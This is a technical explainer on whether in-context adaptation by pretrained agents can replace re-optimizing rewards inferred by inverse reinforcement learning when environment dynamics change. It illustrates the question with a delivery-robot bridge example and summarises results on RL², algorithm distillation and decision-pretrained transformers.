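# In-context adaptation of pretrained agents as a substitute for re-optimizing inferred rewards

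## What goes wrong when a copied policy meets changed dynamics?

Machines can learn a task from recordings of someone doing it. A robot arm copies a human operator, or a driving system copies human drivers, and the copy can work well as long as the world behaves as it did during the recordings. It can fail when the road ices over or the robot has to carry a heavier load. The classic remedy, more than twenty years old, is to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, express it as a numerical reward, and compute new behaviour for that reward under the new conditions. Some newer systems, called pretrained agents, skip these steps. Engineers train these neural networks in advance, usually on many tasks or environments, and the networks then adjust their behaviour from a record of recent events, with no further training. It is not yet known whether this ability makes the older remedy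 unnecessary.

### Policies, dynamics and rewards

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s. The transition function, which is the environment's dynamics, gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. The reward function gives states or actions a numerical score, and the discount factor, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

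A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the agent observes, and possibly its history, to actions. Its value from a starting state is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

To solve an MDP is to find a policy with the highest value. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error, and planning methods compute the answer directly when T and R are known. Either way, an optimal policy chooses in each state the action with the largest value of

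R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V* is the value of acting optimally from there on. The dynamics sit inside this expression. If T changes, a different action can come out on top even though nobody has touched R.

Behaviour cloning skips the whole calculation and trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions, with no model of the demonstrator's aims. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as collecting pairs of states and expert actions, choosing a model, such as a neural network, and a measure of the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated actions, and then adjusting the model until the mismatch is small. The method is appealing because demonstrations capture things that are hard to write down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly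 to grasp a wet cup.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the same demonstrations and infers a reward function that explains them. Most methods repeatedly guess a reward, compute a good policy for it, compare the result with the demonstrations and revise the guess. If the dynamics later change, the inferred reward can be re-optimized, which means computing a new policy for it under the new dynamics.

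### Why the reward should travel better than the policy

A cloned policy can fail even when its environment hasn't changed. A slightly misaligned grasp produces a camera view that no demonstration contained, the next action is worse, and the errors build up. Engineers can counter this drift by asking the expert to label the states the robot actually reaches, as Gammelli and colleagues describe.

Changed dynamics are a separate problem that more recordings from the old environment do not solve. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study two environments with the same states, actions and costs but different transitions. If the expert's path runs through entirely different states in the new environment, even infinite data from the old one cannot determine what the expert would do there. Their example is a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and may crash when it attempts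 a normal turn in a blizzard. They propose a policy that can stop when its demonstrations no longer support a choice, which limits the damage but leaves the task unfinished. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a clone that predicts well in training can still fail, because it may rely on correlations that do not survive a change in the hidden dynamics.

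The case for rewards goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, he argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The same change leaves the reward function intact. If the new environment has extra states, the reward may only need extending to cover them, while the policy may have to be discarded.

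Ng and Russell developed methods for inferring a reward function from demonstrations in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient). The reasoning is that a policy depends on both what the demonstrator wanted and the dynamics of the environment at the time, while a reward function captures only what the demonstrator wanted.

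Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but doesn't learn what to do at junctions the expert never visited. IRL might instead recover a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could even train a different car in another city. Arora and Doshi describe a success on physical hardware, in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning on that reward to teach a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

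The argument is still current. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) open *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with it, but they write that a reward can transfer "in principle", because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. In their tests, a reward inferred under a single dynamics did no better than cloning on new dynamics. For now, we assume that the inferred reward is the true one.

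### A bridge that stops working

Suppose a delivery robot earns 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. It can reach the customer in 4 steps by a bridge (1 to the bridge, 1 across and 2 onward) or in 10 steps by a detour. A demonstrator who wants the highest return uses the bridge and earns 20 − 4 = 16. Behaviour cloning on her deliveries yields a policy that goes to the bridge, crosses it and continues to the customer.

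Then the bridge's surface deteriorates, and each attempt to cross has only a one-in-ten chance of success. A failed attempt uses a step and leaves the robot at the near end. The clone keeps trying because its rule there is still "cross". It needs 10 attempts on average, so a delivery now averages 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 steps and the return drops to 7.

Results vary widely around that average. In about 47% of deliveries the clone gets over within six attempts and beats the detour, but in about one in six it spends more than 20 steps and finishes below zero. Poor copying causes none of this, because the clone does exactly what the demonstrator did, in places where she did it. In that respect the bridge differs from the blizzard. In the basic version of their setting, Goel and colleagues judge a policy against the same expert's policy in the new environment. By that standard, a robot that repeats her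 old habit has no shortfall, even though the habit is no longer worthwhile.

Re-optimization fixes this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the bridge route takes 3 + 1/p steps on average, which is shorter than the detour only when p is above 1/7. When p is 1/10, re-optimization chooses the detour, and the robot earns 10. Only p has changed; the reward is still 20 for the parcel and −1 per step.

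A robot given a memory instead of a new policy still heads for the bridge as usual, because it has met no sign of a change. The first crossing fails, so it turns back and takes the detour. That delivery takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13 steps and earns 7, no better than the clone's average. But if the record of the failure carries over into later episodes (an episode here is one delivery), the robot takes the detour from the start and earns 10 each time.

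| After the bridge deteriorates | First delivery | Later deliveries | Ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 7 on average | 7 on average | about 70 |
| Re-optimized policy, true reward and new dynamics known | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent that uses its history, first crossing fails | 7 | 10 | 97 |

The history matters because the near end of the bridge looks the same before the first attempt as after the ninth, so a policy that depends only on the current observation has to treat those moments alike.

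Access to the history is not enough, though, because one failed crossing is weak evidence about the bridge. From the near end, persisting takes 1/p + 2 more steps on average and turning back takes 11, so turning back is faster only if p is below 1/9. On a bridge that works half the time, the robot should try again. An agent that turns back after one failure must already expect that a bridge that fails once is probably very bad. It could learn to expect this by training in many environments where bridges either hold or hardly ever do. Cloning a demonstrator on a sound bridge would not teach it this, even if its network takes the whole history as input, because no crossing in those recordings failed.

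Always taking the detour would also avoid the problem. This policy is robust because it earns 10 whatever the bridge's condition, but it does not adapt, so it gives up 6 per delivery while the bridge is sound.

### A delivery point that moves

Suppose instead that the bridge is fine but the delivery point has moved without any announcement. The robot crosses at the first attempt and reaches the old address in 4 steps. Its record of states and actions is identical to that of a successful delivery, so observing the dynamics cannot reveal the problem. Only the reward function has changed, since the reward of 20 is now given at a different place.

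An inferred reward doesn't help here either. Re-optimizing the old reward gives the robot an efficient route to the old address, for a return of −4. The argument made by Russell and by Ng and Russell depends on the demonstrator's aims staying the same while the world changes.

The robot needs another kind of information to learn about the move. An instruction with the new address would be enough, and a new demonstration that ends there might be too. If the robot receives its rewards as it goes, the missing reward of 20 rules out the old address but doesn't identify the new one, so the robot still has to search.

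A change in dynamics and a change in reward can alter the best behaviour in the same way, so the best behaviour does not reliably show which one occurred. Suppose the bridge is sound but has a new toll of 7. The bridge route now returns 9 and the detour still returns 10, so the agent should take the detour, just as it should when the bridge is failing. But the toll is a change in reward, and it does not appear in a record of positions and movements.

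The boundary also depends on how we specify the problem. If the reward is 20 for handing the parcel to a particular customer, and the robot can see where she is, then her moving changes the state of the world but not the reward. If the reward is 20 for reaching a fixed spot, the same event changes the reward. A well-chosen reward can turn some changes of goal into ordinary observations, but only when the robot can see the change.

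### What a substitute would have to supply

After any such change, an agent needs to know what is wanted and how the world now works, and it needs a computation that turns both into actions. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) show the classical arrangement, in which a dynamics model and a reward function feed into reinforcement learning or optimal control, which produces a policy. In the bridge example, IRL supplies the reward values of 20 and −1. Someone must still be told that crossings now succeed one time in ten, or estimate it from experience, which engineers call system identification. Then the optimizer has to run again. Training a cloned policy combines the demonstrator's aims and the old dynamics into one rule, so the policy has no separate dynamics model in which to change p.

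In-context adaptation is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its context, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The context is whatever the model receives as input when it acts: past observations and actions, and in some systems also rewards, demonstrations or instructions. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write such a policy as π_θ(a | S_t, C_t), where θ stands for the weights, S_t for the current state and C_t for the context. Only S_t and C_t change between deliveries. Their survey covers in-context reinforcement learning, the branch in which the agent improves by trial and error, usually with rewards in the context. They also note that such an agent is not told which task it faces in a test and has to infer it. Working out from the context what is wanted is called task inference. The moved delivery point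 shows why this differs from working out how the world works.

In-context adaptation can substitute for re-optimizing an inferred reward only if it meets all three needs while the agent acts. The context must carry enough evidence about the new dynamics, one pass through a fixed network must produce roughly the action that a fresh optimization would have produced, and some source must supply information about what is wanted. The natural measure of success is the return in the new environment under the true reward, including the reward lost while finding out about the new dynamics. In the bridge example, that loss is 3 and occurs once.

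This last requirement is easy to overlook because an agent that adapts well, like the robot with a memory that nearly matches the re-optimized policy, can seem to need no reward. A list of states and actions doesn't specify that a 10-step delivery is better than a 13-step one, so the robot must have got that preference from its training, an instruction or rewards in its context. An agent that gets the preference from a reward still depends on rewards, even though it doesn't need to infer one from demonstrations.

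## Does re-optimizing an inferred reward solve the problem?

On the failing bridge, re-optimization earned 10 per delivery because it used the true reward and the true probability of a successful crossing. An agent that adapts in context should come as close to that figure as it can. But re-optimization rarely has such accurate inputs, and errors in the inferred reward or the estimated dynamics lower its return. A second, easier standard for in-context adaptation is therefore the return that re-optimization achieves with an inferred reward.

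### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

While the bridge is sound, the demonstrator earns 16 by crossing it and would earn 10 by the detour. Suppose we add a bonus of 6, given once per delivery for crossing the bridge. The totals become 22 and 10, so she would behave as before, and an IRL method given only her deliveries cannot distinguish this reward from the true one. Once the bridge deteriorates, crossing it earns 13 with the bonus, against 10 for the detour. Re-optimization therefore sends the robot over the bridge, where its true return is 7, no better than the clone's.

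Her deliveries are consistent with any bonus above −6, but any bonus above 3 makes the robot act wrongly after the change. The recordings give no reason to prefer a bonus of 0 to a bonus of 6.

Researchers narrow the choice by assuming that the demonstrator is a little inconsistent. In the entropy-regularized model, she maximizes her reward plus a small extra amount for varying her actions, so she takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones. How often she detours therefore indicates how strongly she prefers the bridge. With enough recordings, an IRL method could infer that the gap is 6 points, not 12, and so reject the bonus.

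Even then, one kind of ambiguity survives, known as potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the terms that shaping adds to a reward cancel along a route except at its two ends. Every route between the same two places gains the same amount, so the best route stays the best. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on a 1999 result by Ng and others, which shows that shaping is the only reward change sure to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

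### How a reward absorbs the old dynamics

Shaping does no harm if the reward depends on where the robot actually ends up. Suppose every place on the customer's side of the bridge has a potential of 6 and every place on the robot's side has a potential of 0. Both routes finish on the customer's side, so both gain 6. When the bridge is failing, the totals are 13 for the bridge and 16 for the detour, so re-optimization correctly picks the detour.

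Problems arise when the reward depends only on state and action, as in many IRL methods. On the sound bridge, the action "cross" always led to the far side, so a method can assign the 6 points to the action itself, which then gives −1 + 6 = 5. This makes no detectable difference while the bridge is sound. On the failing bridge, however, this reward gives 5 for every attempt, including the nine in ten that fail. Crossing takes ten attempts on average, which give 50 in total, so the bridge route scores an average of −1 + 50 − 2 + 20 = 67.

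| Reward that the robot optimizes | Sound bridge: bridge / detour | Failing bridge: bridge / detour | True return after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 16 / 10 | 7 / 10 | 10 |
| Bonus of 6 for getting across | 22 / 10 | 13 / 10 | 7 |
| Shaped, depends on where the robot ends up | 22 / 16 | 13 / 16 | 10 |
| Shaped, depends on state and action only | 22 / 16 | 67 / 16 | 7 |

The same thing happens in general. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the policy is optimal for the reward

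r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where λ sets the size of the premium for varied actions. One demonstrator therefore leaves one free number per state. The last term contains T, the transition function of the environment where she made the recordings. This means that an inferred reward can depend on the old dynamics, just as a policy does.

### Restricting the reward to states

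Fu and colleagues tackled this by limiting what the reward can depend on. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier and a policy in alternation. The classifier learns to separate the demonstrator's steps from the policy's steps, and the policy learns from a reward computed from the classifier's output, until the two sets of steps look alike. The classifier has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

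If f can be any function of state and action, training pushes it towards the demonstrator's advantage function, which measures how good each action is compared with her usual behaviour in the old environment. Optimizing that function in a new environment mostly reproduces her old choices. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms absorb the shaping, and only g, which depends on the state alone, is used as the reward in the new environment.

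Re-optimizing an inferred reward provably works if both the inferred and true rewards depend only on the state and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. An inferred reward that reproduces the optimal policy then equals the true reward up to a constant. Conversely, a reward that yields the right policy under all dynamics provably depends only on the state.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and after training the researchers moved the wall to block the old path. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a related method that learns a policy but no reusable reward.

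| What ran in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy re-optimized for the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Policy re-optimized for the state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy re-optimized for the state-and-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it reached only about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. The state-and-action reward was re-optimized in the same way, but in the maze it did slightly worse than the copied policy because it rewarded the agent for following the blocked path.

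State-only rewards cannot represent preferences between actions, such as a preference for saving effort. On a standard running task (the "half-cheetah") with no change in dynamics, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

### Why demonstrations under different dynamics help

Watching the demonstrator under more than one set of dynamics also reduces the ambiguity. Suppose she makes more deliveries after the bridge deteriorates. She takes the detour, which rules out every bonus above 3 and the reward that gives 5 per attempt. Some wrong rewards remain. A bonus of −4 fits both sets of deliveries, but it would send the robot on the detour when the bridge works one time in five, even though the bridge is still the better route by 12 to 10.

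For the entropy-regularized demonstrator, Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for identifying the reward up to a constant. The formula above must yield the same reward in both environments, with one unknown function v for each, which gives a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. A shaping term that leaves the demonstrator's policy unchanged under one transition function usually changes it under a different one, and when the rank condition holds, only a constant leaves both policies unchanged. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions.

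It always fails when the environment contains a variable the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. Adding a reward for windy days changes no decision, so it would do no harm, but no number of demonstrators can reveal whether it is there. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a milder condition for transfer to one particular new environment. Every reward that fits the existing demonstrations works there if and only if watching the demonstrator there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrators under four wind patterns were enough to infer a reward that produced the right policy under new winds, even though the reward was still ambiguous.

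These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much can go wrong when it has only a finite set of recordings, using two environments in which the agent's actions have almost no effect on what happens next. The rank condition holds, but because the actions matter so little, the true reward with its sign reversed also fits both demonstrators almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, the reversed reward leads to poor behaviour.

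They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that its demonstrations cannot detect, and these sets are subspaces with angles between them. The smallest angle is always zero, because a constant belongs to every such set. The next smallest, θ, controls the guarantee. If the demonstrators fall short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the inferred reward, then the return lost in any new environment is at most proportional to

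ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. With a single demonstrator, the guarantee covers only environments close to hers. The constants are also very large. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound for the usual entropy model is 4¹², or about 17 million. These are worst-case bounds, and in the researchers' own grid experiments rewards did transfer better as the two training environments became more different.

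Demonstrations can also leave out places that matter once the environment changes. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a new environment changes which states people visit, as when a closed train line sends commuters onto other routes. A demonstrator who always uses the bridge leaves no record of the detour. If she strongly dislikes something along it, the robot will discover the problem only after it has switched routes. Tran and colleagues pool demonstrations from many people in the same environment, assuming that their behaviour varies along only a few dimensions, so that one person's recordings can fill gaps in another's.

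### How much re-optimization gains in practice

Villin and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing copied policies and re-optimized rewards on the same unseen dynamics. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, drawn from one or more of 10 training dynamics, and was then tested on 1,000 new dynamics. The score is worst-case suboptimality, the largest loss of return across the 1,000 relative to the optimal policy for the true reward.

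The researchers used two kinds of training set. In the uniformly diverse sets, every pair of dynamics differed to a similar degree. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, some dynamics were much more isolated than others. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Method | Training dynamics | What runs in a new environment | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
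| Behaviour cloning | One | The same policy everywhere | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | A policy re-optimized for each | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | A policy re-optimized for each | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Robust imitation | Several | The same policy everywhere | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking the dynamics in turn | Several | A policy re-optimized for each | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL with environment design | Several | A policy re-optimized for each | 3.32 | 16.52 |
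| Active IRL | Several | A policy re-optimized for each | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Active IRL chooses the dynamics for each new demonstration by estimating which would provide the most information about the reward. Environment design, an earlier method, looks for dynamics in which the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. The theoretical guarantees apply to a version of active IRL that starts by taking the dynamics in turn. That version scored slightly worse, at 2.93 and 13.63.

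With one training environment, inferring a reward and re-optimizing it did worse than plain cloning on both kinds of set. The optimizer had full knowledge of each new environment, so the inferred reward caused the poor results. GAIL did worst. This fits the warning by Fu and colleagues that GAIL's classifier is unsuitable as a reward because, once training succeeds, its output is the same for every state and action.

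On the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from varied demonstrations. Robust imitation, which trains a single policy for several dynamics, cut cloning's loss by two-thirds without inferring a reward to re-optimize, and active IRL improved on it by only about 2 points. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, robust imitation did worse than cloning, perhaps because no single policy suits environments that require opposite actions in the same state. Active IRL had about half the loss of robust imitation. But inferring a reward from demonstrations collected under each dynamics in turn barely beat cloning even there, so the choice of demonstrations mattered as much as the decision to infer a reward.

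In a separate test on mazes, active IRL did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The demonstrator's aimless wandering in these mazes was informative because it showed she had no preference among the places she could reach.

None of these methods adapts in context. Robust imitation runs one policy with no memory of what has happened, and the reward methods receive a complete description of each new environment before they act. The experiments don't test a policy with memory, trained on the same varied demonstrations, which would have to discover the new dynamics as it acted. They also use small environments and rewards that are linear in known features, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to robots.

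### What re-optimization costs

Re-optimizing the reward requires information about the new dynamics. Tran and colleagues assume that someone specifies them. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use recorded transitions from the new environment, which need not include rewards. Errors in both the inferred reward and the estimated dynamics then affect the new policy. If the reward is inferred first and then held fixed while a policy is optimized for it in the new environment, some of the error from the first stage passes directly into the second. Hao and colleagues show that solving both problems together removes the leading part of that error. However, the reward estimate then depends on data from the new environment, which weakens the case for inferring a reward once and using it anywhere.

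Re-optimization loses much of its advantage if the robot has to learn the dynamics by acting. Suppose the delivery robot has the true reward but must estimate the chance of crossing from its own attempts since the change. Its first attempt fails, the estimate drops to zero, and the optimizer sends it back to the detour. It earns 97 over ten deliveries, the same as the robot with a memory. It also has to know that something has changed. If it pools the failure with 20 earlier successes, its estimate stays above 95% and it keeps trying to cross.

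Computation is another problem. Villin and colleagues revise the reward 100 times per estimate, and for each revision they solve one reinforcement learning problem per training environment in use, or up to 1,000 problems with 10 environments. Testing the result on 1,000 new dynamics requires solving another 1,000. Tran and colleagues reduce the computation needed to recover many people's rewards by solving for a few shared components, which made their method up to 13 times faster with 128 reward functions, but each new environment still requires new planning.

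Finding the optimal policy takes a quick calculation in an environment with 20 states, but can take a full training run for a robot controlled by a neural network. Even with the right reward, the disabled ant had to learn to crawl by trial and error in its altered body. Villin and colleagues suggest spreading the computation across environments by training one policy that takes the dynamics as an input. Such a policy could act in a new environment without re-optimization, provided there was some way to determine the dynamics.

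## How does an agent learn from rewards in its context?

In-context reinforcement learning gives a policy its own history instead of a description of the dynamics, and the policy must learn during training to use that history to choose better actions. Researchers mainly use three training methods, which differ in what the policy maximizes or copies.

### RL²: maximizing reward over several episodes

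In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. In each training trial, the agent spends a fixed number of episodes in a new environment drawn at random from a large family. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode, then outputs an action and updates its hidden state. The hidden state persists across episodes and resets only when the trial ends.

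An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximize

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where the sum runs over every step of every episode in the trial, and the average covers the random choice of environment. In effect, the loss is this total with its sign reversed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the result as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. At test time the weights stay fixed. The agent enters an unfamiliar environment with a blank hidden state, and anything it learns there has to go into that state.

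Counting reward over the whole trial gives the agent a reason to explore. Suppose that one bridge in five is sound and the others work one time in ten. For a single delivery, the robot should take the detour, which earns 10, because trying the bridge and turning back if it fails earns only about 9.5 on average. Over ten deliveries, the detour earns 100, but using the bridge until it first fails earns about 110.

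Duan and colleagues first tested the method on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" that pay out with different unknown probabilities. With 50 arms and 10 picks, RL² earned 6.8, against 6.5 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method that was given the distribution of payout probabilities. With 500 picks, RL² earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The shortfall came from the reinforcement learning that set the network's weights, because the network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices.

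RL² was also tested on randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, in which both the rewards and the transitions varied. Over 10 episodes, it collected a reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes, it collected slightly less than the best hand-designed algorithm, 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9.

### Algorithm distillation: copying a learner

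Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced this outer round of reinforcement learning with prediction. They ran an existing learning algorithm separately on each of many training tasks and saved its whole learning history, from clumsy first attempts to near-optimal behaviour. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict every action in these histories. The loss is

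L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

where n numbers the training tasks, oₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action that the algorithm took, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. In practice, the transformer receives a stretch of history that spans several episodes.

This is behaviour cloning, but the algorithm being imitated keeps improving its policy. A transformer that predicts the algorithm's next action well therefore has to infer both how the algorithm currently behaves and how it is about to improve. At test time, the transformer starts a new task with an empty context. Each step adds an observation, an action and a reward, and the oldest entries drop out once the context is full.

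Laskin and colleagues tested the method on tasks that require exploration. They compared it with RL², which they trained for a billion steps as an approximate upper limit.

| Task | Set-up | Result of algorithm distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed bandit | 10 arms, 100 picks; reward favours odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test | Nearly as good as the algorithm it copied; RL² did not adapt to the reversal |
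| Dark Room | 9 × 9 grid, invisible goal, 20 steps per episode | Matched RL² |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 17 × 17 grid, a single reward for reaching the goal | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 9 × 9 grid, invisible key and then invisible door, 50 steps per episode | Near-optimal, with under 2,000 of 6,561 possible tasks seen in training |
| Watermaze | 3D pool seen through a camera, hidden platform, 50 steps per episode | Within 13% of RL² |

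The reversed bandit is the strongest evidence that the transformer had learned a procedure, because a network that had only memorized which arms tend to give rewards would have kept choosing odd-numbered ones. The algorithm it copied, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours arms whose value is still uncertain and works regardless of which arms give rewards.

The transformer also learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithms it copied, although those algorithms eventually performed slightly better. In one experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each history, so the remaining episodes were ten episodes of progress apart, and the transformer learned to improve in larger steps.

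### Why expert recordings do not produce a learner

As a baseline, which they call expert distillation, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer with the same inputs and loss, but only on recordings of experts. The model did better than chance on bandits like those in training, but in most of the other environments it failed to explore or improve, and in Watermaze it learned nothing.

The reason is that an expert in Dark Room already knows where the goal is and walks straight there, so the recordings never show a search or what to do after one fails. The expert's first steps also point toward the goal, so a model trained on these recordings can predict the rest of the route by continuing in the same direction. When the model acts alone, its first steps are close to arbitrary, but it continues them as if an expert had chosen them.

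The researchers also tested whether each model would copy the behaviour in its context or improve on it. They filled the context with behaviour from various stages of a learning history, from nearly random to nearly expert, and had each model continue from there. Expert distillation roughly maintained the level of performance in the context, while algorithm distillation improved from every starting point until it was close to optimal.

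So whether a cloned policy can adapt depends on whom it copies. Recordings of a robot that is still learning its delivery route would include failed crossings followed by detours, and a copy with enough memory could learn that one follows the other. Laskin and colleagues found that near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

Neither kind of copying infers a reward function, but algorithm distillation still needs someone to supply rewards while the agent is at work.

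### Decision-pretrained transformers: predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left out the learning history and trained directly on correct answers. Each training example starts with a randomly drawn task and a set D of transitions from it, where each transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The transitions can come from random behaviour. The researchers then pick a separate query state s and label it with a*, the optimal action there. The transformer receives s and D and learns to predict a*, with the loss

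L(θ) = − Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where M_θ gives the transformer's probability for each action and Dⱼ contains the first j transitions. Including every j teaches the model to answer with little evidence as well as with a lot.

At test time, if the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is given an existing dataset, it takes the action it rates most likely. If it starts with no data, it samples actions from its predicted probabilities and adds each finished episode to D, the dataset in its context.

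Sampling matters because the predicted probabilities express uncertainty about the task. Suppose the transformer has learned to predict the labels perfectly. Its probability for an action a is then

M_θ(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a | s)

where τ runs over the possible tasks, P(τ | D) is the probability of each task given the data, and π*_τ is the optimal policy for that task. Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a task at random according to the evidence and taking the action that would be best in it. This is posterior sampling, an established method of exploration that usually requires expensive calculations. The transformer approximates the answer in one pass.

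Suppose that half of the training bridges work half the time and the rest work one time in ten. After one failed crossing, the probability that the bridge is the worse kind is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. A perfectly trained DPT therefore chooses the detour on 64% of its next deliveries. With three failures and no successes in its data, the figure rises to 85%.

Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under conditions that practical systems meet only roughly. The transformer must fit its training distribution exactly, and the recorded actions in D must not depend on hidden knowledge of the task, which rules out expert demonstrations. The model must also take as input the actions it has already chosen in the current episode. Otherwise, it could in effect draw a different task at each step, heading for the bridge and then turning towards the detour without having learned anything new.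 The version in their experiments omits this input.

There is also a bound on the regret, the total reward lost compared with the optimal policy. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks. But the bound is also proportional to the largest ratio between a task's frequency in testing and its frequency in training. This ratio is infinite if a test task never appeared in training, so the bound then gives no guarantee.

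Posterior sampling never takes an action that is useful only for the information it provides. Suppose the robot could spend one step reading a notice about the condition of the bridge. DPT's training labels come from an optimal policy that is already given the condition, so they never include reading the notice, and a perfectly trained DPT never reads it. RL² could learn to read it, because doing so raises the total reward over the trial.

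In a 10 × 10 Dark Room with 20 goals held out of training, DPT achieved a return of 61.5 when given recordings of random behaviour that averaged 1.1. When it explored on its own, it solved new tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². It did about as well when the labels came from agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the method does not strictly require optimal labels.

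### Most of these tests change the goal

An agent in Dark Room observes only its own position, so it can find the goal only through the reward. Moving left takes it one square left in every task, and only the goal's location varies. The same is true of the key, the door and the hidden platform, and the reversed bandit changes only which arms give reward. These experiments therefore test task inference, as in the example of the delivery point that moved. They show little about cases like the bridge that stopped working.

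Lee and colleagues ran one small experiment that varied only the dynamics. In Dark Room (Permuted), the goal stays in a corner but the effects of the five actions are shuffled, so that "left" might move the agent up. They tested DPT on 20 arrangements not used in training. Given 100 recorded steps, it found the optimal policy every time, with a return of 83. Starting without data, it became nearly optimal within one episode of identifying the arrangement.

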